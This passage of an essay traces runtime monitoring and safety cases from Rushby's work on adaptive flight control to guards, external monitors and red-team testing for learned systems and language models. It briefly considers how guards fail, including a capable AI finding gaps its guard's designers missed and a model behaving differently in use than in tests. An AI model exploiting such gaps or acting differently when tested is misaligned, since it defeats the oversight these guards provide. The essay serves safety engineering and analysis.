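This result is for systems like the reactor, which either channel can put into a safe state. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so Littlewood and Rushby derive separate bounds for a system in which an operational channel does all the work and a monitor can only raise an alarm:

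missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

false alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + F_B2|np × P_B2

The symbols mean:

- F_A: how often per hour the operational channel violates a safety property.
- P_B1: the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations.
- M₁: the hourly rate of missed failures due to parts that the channel and the monitor share, such as sensors.
- P_B2: the probability that the monitor is imperfect in the other direction, so that it can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong.
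- F_B2|np: how often per hour it raises false alarms if it is imperfect in that way ("np" stands for "not perfect").
- M₂: the hourly rate of false alarms due to shared parts.

Suppose the operational channel violates a safety property once in a million hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect at detecting this, and shared parts add 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The bound on missed failures is then 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, slightly above the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition.

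For false alarms, suppose the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect and, if imperfect, would raise one false alarm every 1,000 hours. With the same 10⁻¹⁰ for shared parts, the bound is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target. Rushby's example fleet flies 10⁷ hours in its lifetime, so the bounds allow about 0.01 missed failures and ten false alarms.

The difference arises because a missed failure requires both the operational channel and the monitor to go wrong, whereas the monitor alone can cause a false alarm. The consequences also matter, so Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the harm that kind of failure causes. If a fuel monitor on the A340 raises a false alarm, the crew work through their standard procedures and little harm results.

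With the mode switch, a false alarm could be catastrophic. In that case the 10⁻⁹ target applies to false alarms too, and P_B2 in the example would have to fall from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁶. The developer could instead show that false alarms are harmless by proving that the adaptive controller flies an undamaged aircraft safely. But a developer who could prove that might as well leave out the switch and always use the adaptive controller.

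Aviation guidance already gave some support to pairing a complex channel with a simple monitor. It suggests that a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor can meet the requirements for Level A. Littlewood and Rushby offer their bounds as a formal basis for such rules. They leave adaptive control and recovery after an alarm to future work, so the bounds don't cover whether the adaptive controller would save the aircraft.

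### How far to trust the numbers

In practice, assessors have only beliefs about the true values of these probabilities, and their beliefs about the two channels may be connected. For example, an assessor who sees the operational channel fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less as well. Multiplying the two estimates would then give too low a figure.

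For reactor-type systems, Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels, which makes the bound approximately C + P_A × P_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the failure of A and 10⁻² for the imperfection of B, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels would not help much, because C would still be 10⁻⁵ even if the assessor could justify 10⁻⁴ for each channel and so reduce their product to 10⁻⁸.

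They leave C out of the bounds for monitored systems, arguing that the monitor differs enough from the operational channel that beliefs about the two can be independent. This is hard to accept for the 2009 design, in which the monitor is derived from the conventional controller's safety case. If the analysts overlook a hazard, the controller may not handle it and the monitor won't check for it. The monitor can still catch violations of a claim that the analysts wrongly believed they had established.

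Later work doesn't require an estimate of how the beliefs are connected, but its results are conservative. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, show that an assessor can multiply the two claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. Someone who is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻², can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. The same beliefs give a bound of only about 0.05 on the average failure probability, because they don't rule out a 5% chance that the system always fails. If the assessor is also certain that the two values are no worse than 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, this bound falls to about 10⁻⁵.

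Perfection is also difficult to establish by testing, because a long run without failures may mean that a system is perfect or only that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. Tests can slowly raise confidence in quasi-perfection. In one illustrative case, the bound on the probability that a channel is not quasi-perfect falls only from 0.78 to 0.74 after 100,000 demands without a failure, but to about 0.00014 after ten million. Both of these refinements are for reactor-type systems, so they don't directly improve the bounds for an aircraft's monitor.

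This mathematics doesn't help if the monitor checks the wrong property. On Flight 903 the monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen an implausible roll rate as the sign of a faulty bus, and on that flight the sign was misleading. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". They think fuel distribution would have been a good property to monitor on the A340, because it would have given an early warning with little risk of false alarms. They doubt that a monitor was the right solution for Flight 903. The mode switch looks more like the problem on Flight 903, since the monitor may have to infer damage from control errors that severe turbulence or a bad sensor could also cause.

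### Rushby's change of view

Rushby later gave up on the automatic switch. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides filed under 2011, he calls automated switchover "impossible to certify in my view" and adds that pilots would never use a manual switch. He gives no detailed argument for this, but the harm false alarms could do is a good reason to agree. He also doubts the usual motives for adaptive control and doubts that damage can be specified in advance. He concludes that the certifier may as well assume that the airplane is undamaged.

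Rushby preferred Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which the untrusted adaptive controller flies the aircraft as long as it stays inside a safe region. At the edge of the region, a certified controller takes over. Engineers can define the region with a Lyapunov function V(x), which assigns a number to each state x of the aircraft. They choose V so that its value falls whenever the certified controller is flying, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. They then set a limit c such that the certified controller can recover from any state where V(x) ≤ c. The monitor only has to calculate V and compare it with c, a check Rushby likens to a guardrail.

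Rushby thought this would work well for trimming each aircraft more efficiently and reducing the number of gain schedules. The adaptive controller would provide the performance, so the certified controllers would only need to be safe. They could therefore be crude, which should make them cheaper to develop and certify than ordinary controllers.

Simplex also makes false alarms much less dangerous. In the 2009 design, a false alarm switches the aircraft from a certified controller to an uncertified one. In Simplex, it switches the aircraft to the certified controller, and the only effect is less efficient flight for a while. Missed failures become the greater worry because the untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft. If it reached the edge of the safe region once every 1,000 hours, P_B1 would have to be about 10⁻⁶ to meet the 10⁻⁹ target, even with no failures in shared parts. That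 is a strong claim, but it is more plausible for a monitor that checks a single inequality than for one that has to recognise damage.

Much of the 2009 proposal still applies after this change. A developer would still need a safety case for the certified controller and the monitor, and could still use formal proofs to find the assumptions behind that case. But Rushby abandoned the use NASA mainly wanted, in which adaptive control rescues a damaged aircraft. Engineers calculate the safe region for an intact aircraft, and the certified controller may be unable to fly one that has lost part of its tail. Rushby suggests removing the guardrail in such "Hail Mary" situations, but he acknowledges that deciding when to remove it is the same switchover problem.

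## How the proposal compares with later debates on machine learning

NASA and the FAA kept funding studies of adaptive flight software after Rushby gave up on the automatic switch. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms for NASA and identified the certification gaps for each kind. Like Rushby, they traced the barrier to certification to the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's behaviour before it operates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues followed this in June with a conference paper on unmanned aircraft, which offered strategies they thought might make certification possible.

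### The FAA's study of adaptive software

The FAA's study examined the software standard in more detail. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) used one adaptive flight controller as an example and looked for objectives in DO-178B and DO-178C that it would have trouble meeting. (This is Chris Wilkinson of Honeywell, not the Peter Wilkinson who answered Leveson.) The FAA published the findings but did not adopt them as policy.

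In their FAA study, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that testing cannot be the main source of assurance, because a network can learn far too many different states. They recommend that the developer first build a safety case for the whole system, derive from it the properties that the controller must have, and only then apply DO-178C, relying more on proof and simulation than on tests. They therefore keep the software standard, whereas Rushby had thought it unproductive to fit a neural network to DO-178B. They believe existing regulation already allows their approach.

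For their example, they want the developer to prove in advance that the controller is stable and that its learning converges, and monitors to check both again in flight. The controller should take over only when appropriate. A "fader" should blend one controller into the other so that the change doesn't jolt the aircraft, and the network may begin learning before it takes control. It should stop learning when the aircraft's responses are too small to be informative, because it would otherwise adapt to noise.

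Wilkinson and colleagues cite both of Rushby's 2008 papers for the in-flight checks, so his influence there is documented. His influence on the safety case is less clear. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, called for online monitoring and a "certification case" at the same Honolulu conference, and the FAA study cites that paper too. The study's bibliography also lists a 2007 University of York report on safety cases for advanced control software. Several groups evidently had similar ideas.

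The study also keeps the part of the design that Rushby had dropped, in which a system that tracks the aircraft's health would decide when to engage adaptive control. A fader makes a mistaken switch gentler, but it doesn't remove the problem of false alarms.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tools they need don't exist. Nobody has a way to sort a network's possible learned states into a manageable number of classes, or to measure what share of them the developer has checked. This is hard because even a network with 100 weights, with the range of each divided in half, has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. They recommend confining each learned parameter to a known range, which a monitor can easily check, but all the combinations within those ranges remain possible.

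### Frozen models and learning ones

Regulators have since made the problem easier by starting with systems that stop learning before approval. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that the developer has frozen before approval. The FAA's AI roadmap, also from 2024, separates "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which still do.

Detailed rules have developed slowly. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) lists AS6983, a joint process standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, as work in progress in 2022. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving toward requirements for particular domains as of September 2026.

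Freezing the model removes several of the difficulties Rushby described. The certifier can examine the final configuration, and a test passed on the ground still applies in the air. Traceability remains a problem, because the weights come from training examples instead of written requirements. Rushby, however, was addressing systems that change in flight, so a regulator could solve the traceability problem for frozen models without being any closer to approving an adaptive controller.

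Unmanned aircraft offer a possible way around this. The standards body ASTM has a standard practice, F3269, for certified aircraft that use functions nobody has fully assured. Runtime assurance keeps those functions within bounds. One of the worked examples is a neural network for adaptive flight control. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Collins Aerospace, 2020) describes the goal of an earlier version, which was for the FAA to accept the monitors as sufficient so that the complex function could evolve without recertification of the whole vehicle. The FAA had not made this a rule.

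If a monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on what the complex function does, it should hold whether engineers update that function on the ground or the function updates itself in flight. The arrangement closely resembles the Simplex design that Rushby came to prefer. But the Collins slides refer to a 2013 Air Force study of runtime assurance, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that Rushby influenced the arrangement.

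### Guarding what nobody understands

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby cite Rushby's 2008 paper *Runtime Certification* for the idea of checking safety properties during operation. They also point to older methods for using off-the-shelf software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems.

The argument begins with the limits of testing. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way would take about a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Aircraft makers need far less testing because they understand their designs. If they are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction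 for roughly the next 10n. So 10,000 hours of testing might support a prediction for the 100,000 hours that a new fleet flies in its first year, and that year's experience then helps to support a prediction for the next.

Nobody has this prior confidence in a large neural network, because its developers find the weights by experiment and cannot explain in detail how those weights produce the output. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but think it falls well short of what assurance requires.

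A network that learns in flight also makes it harder to build up confidence year by year. That method assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers must rule out effects such as the gradual accumulation of internal state. An adaptive controller accumulates state by design, so its good record last year is evidence about the weights it had then, which may differ from its current ones.

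They propose trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can understand. Suppose an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe anywhere within a certain block of airspace. A guard can read the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system and use conventional guidance to turn it back at the boundary. The safety case depends on the guard, the navigation and the guidance, and requires almost no assumptions about the AI. In the 2009 design, by contrast, the monitor checked a conventional controller and brought in the adaptive one when trouble arose.

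### When the guard depends on learned perception

The airspace guard works because conventional instruments measure the aircraft's position. Most of the monitors that Rushby discussed in 2008 and 2009 also relied on quantities that sensors measure, such as fuel level and rate of climb. A self-driving car's guard has to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead, which no sensor measures directly. The car uses machine learning to turn camera images and laser or radar returns into a model of its surroundings.

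*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the guard in effect simulates each proposed action against this model and checks whether the result is safe. Engineers can model the physics of braking and steering by hand and assure it by ordinary methods. But if a pedestrian is missing from the model, even a flawless guard will approve driving into them. In terms of Rushby's theorems, the proof is still valid, but its assumption that the model is accurate is false. Monitoring that assumption would require a second, independent view of the road, which may itself depend on machine learning.

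Perception can also fail when the sensors detect a person. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, and then switched between the two for about a second. It classified her as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, as "unknown" at 1.5 and as a bicycle again at 1.2. Because of these changes, the system never calculated her path. A guard using the same model would have had no path to check either. The car combined its sensor data unusually badly, and later designs do this better, but Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that nobody knows how to assure the later designs either.

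One option is a guard simple enough not to need learned perception, such as automatic emergency braking triggered by radar. Engineers can assure such a system for a narrow situation, say forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it doesn't protect against most other hazards, and a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. This is a milder form of the difficulty with the mode switch.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the main system and the emergency system. Suppose the main system sees an object ahead, takes it for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would eventually detect an obstruction and brake hard. An intermediate system with its own learned perception could notice the object earlier and change lanes as a precaution. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because it is only meant to reduce how often the emergency system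 has to brake. The benefit is hard to quantify because both learned systems may misread the same difficult scene.

In the longer term, they hope to reverse the direction of perception, so that the system uses its model to predict the next sensor readings and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error would count as a surprise and trigger a slower, more careful process. This would provide the continuous check on the model that the guard lacks. However, it can catch only errors that show up in the sensor data. If the cameras barely register a dark object that is also missing from the model, the prediction will look quite accurate.

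### Safe AI or the safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) extend the argument to language models. They observe that as AI makes up more of a system, developers put more of their effort into making the AI itself safe. They consider this the wrong way round and want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

They reason that a language model produces false statements by the same process as true ones. Further training suppresses many harmful outputs, but it will miss some because there are huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. They call aligning opaque systems an "intractable problem". They therefore argue that regulators should look at the deployed system and its setting, and require safeguards such as external monitoring and a safe way to fail.

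There are also good arguments against relying on external checks, and some draw on Bloomfield and Rushby's own concessions. An external check is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with an aircraft's position or a mathematical proof. This is often not the case for research or business correspondence, where nobody can specify a correct result in advance. The guard may then need to be about as capable as the system it guards, which brings back the problem of trusting an AI. A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants, such as helping to plan an attack. Finally, a guard covers only the dangers its designers considered, whereas a model that has learned to avoid harm might also behave well in situations nobody foresaw.

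The most ambitious proposal for making the AI itself safe is "Guaranteed Safe AI", whose proponents want to verify a system's behaviour against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative. Solvers of the kind Rushby used in 2009 have verified small neural networks, but not large ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a safety case to give the AI some "credit" for its own reliability and rely on its guards for the rest. Their preference for guards is convincing for a system with a narrow physical task, but less so for a general assistant. It also depends partly on their view in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was a long way off, which the progress of 2026 has made hard to defend. A system more capable than the people who designed its guard might find gaps they had missed.

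### Safety cases for general-purpose models

By then other researchers, such as Marie Buhl and colleagues in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), had proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, Barrett and colleagues have applied the method to an AI safety case. Rushby's later work therefore had a direct influence, but the papers on adaptive flight control may not have, since safety cases were already well established in other industries.

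In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare these efforts with how engineers assure an aircraft system. The engineers begin by describing the environment and what the system must do in it. They look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. They specify, build and verify the design only after these steps. The safety case connects all these steps.

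They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in verification. They attribute all the failures to requirements that didn't adequately cover the hazards, and to mistakes in the steps leading up to those requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the system that pushed the nose down. This fits Rushby's complaint in 2008 that correct software can still be unsafe.

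It is also a problem for general-purpose models, because those early steps are the ones their developers are least able to carry out. An aircraft controller has one task on one type of aircraft, but a company that trains a language model doesn't know whether its customers will use it to write advertisements or summarize medical records. Rushby's "delayed binding" then extends even to the system's purpose, which is still undecided when the developer's work is finished.

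Suppose a hospital uses the model to summarize patients' notes. The hospital can identify the hazard that a summary leaves out an allergy, and it can use ordinary software to check each summary against the patient's list of allergies. It can then write something like the safety case that Rushby had in mind, with a definite claim and a guard. The model's developer, however, would need to make a claim about every use. A proof could assume that the list of hazards is complete, and stating that assumption openly is better than leaving it implicit, but the developer has no good evidence for it.

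Companies and governments have dealt with this by concentrating on worst cases, such as help with weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the nuclear industry, where engineers design a plant to survive the largest credible earthquake or tsunami. They doubt that anyone can list an adequate set of such events for AI, and object that nobody has explained how the current ones were chosen. They propose adding detailed studies of representative uses. These studies would show which assurance methods work, but they couldn't provide assurance about unstudied uses.

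Rushby's insistence on explicit assumptions applies much better to machine learning. A developer may argue that a model is safe because testers could not get it to do anything dangerous. This assumes that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Once the developer has written these assumptions down, others can look for evidence against them. The assumptions also show how weak the evidence is. Bloomfield and Rushby think that methods such as attempted attacks and random testing give very low confidence, and that the field lacks theories connecting test results to behaviour in use.

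Independent assessment also matters for machine learning because, as Leveson's criticism suggests, developers want their own system to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same point to components as well as people. None of the company or national safety frameworks they examined in 2024 mentioned external guards or several layers of defence. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".
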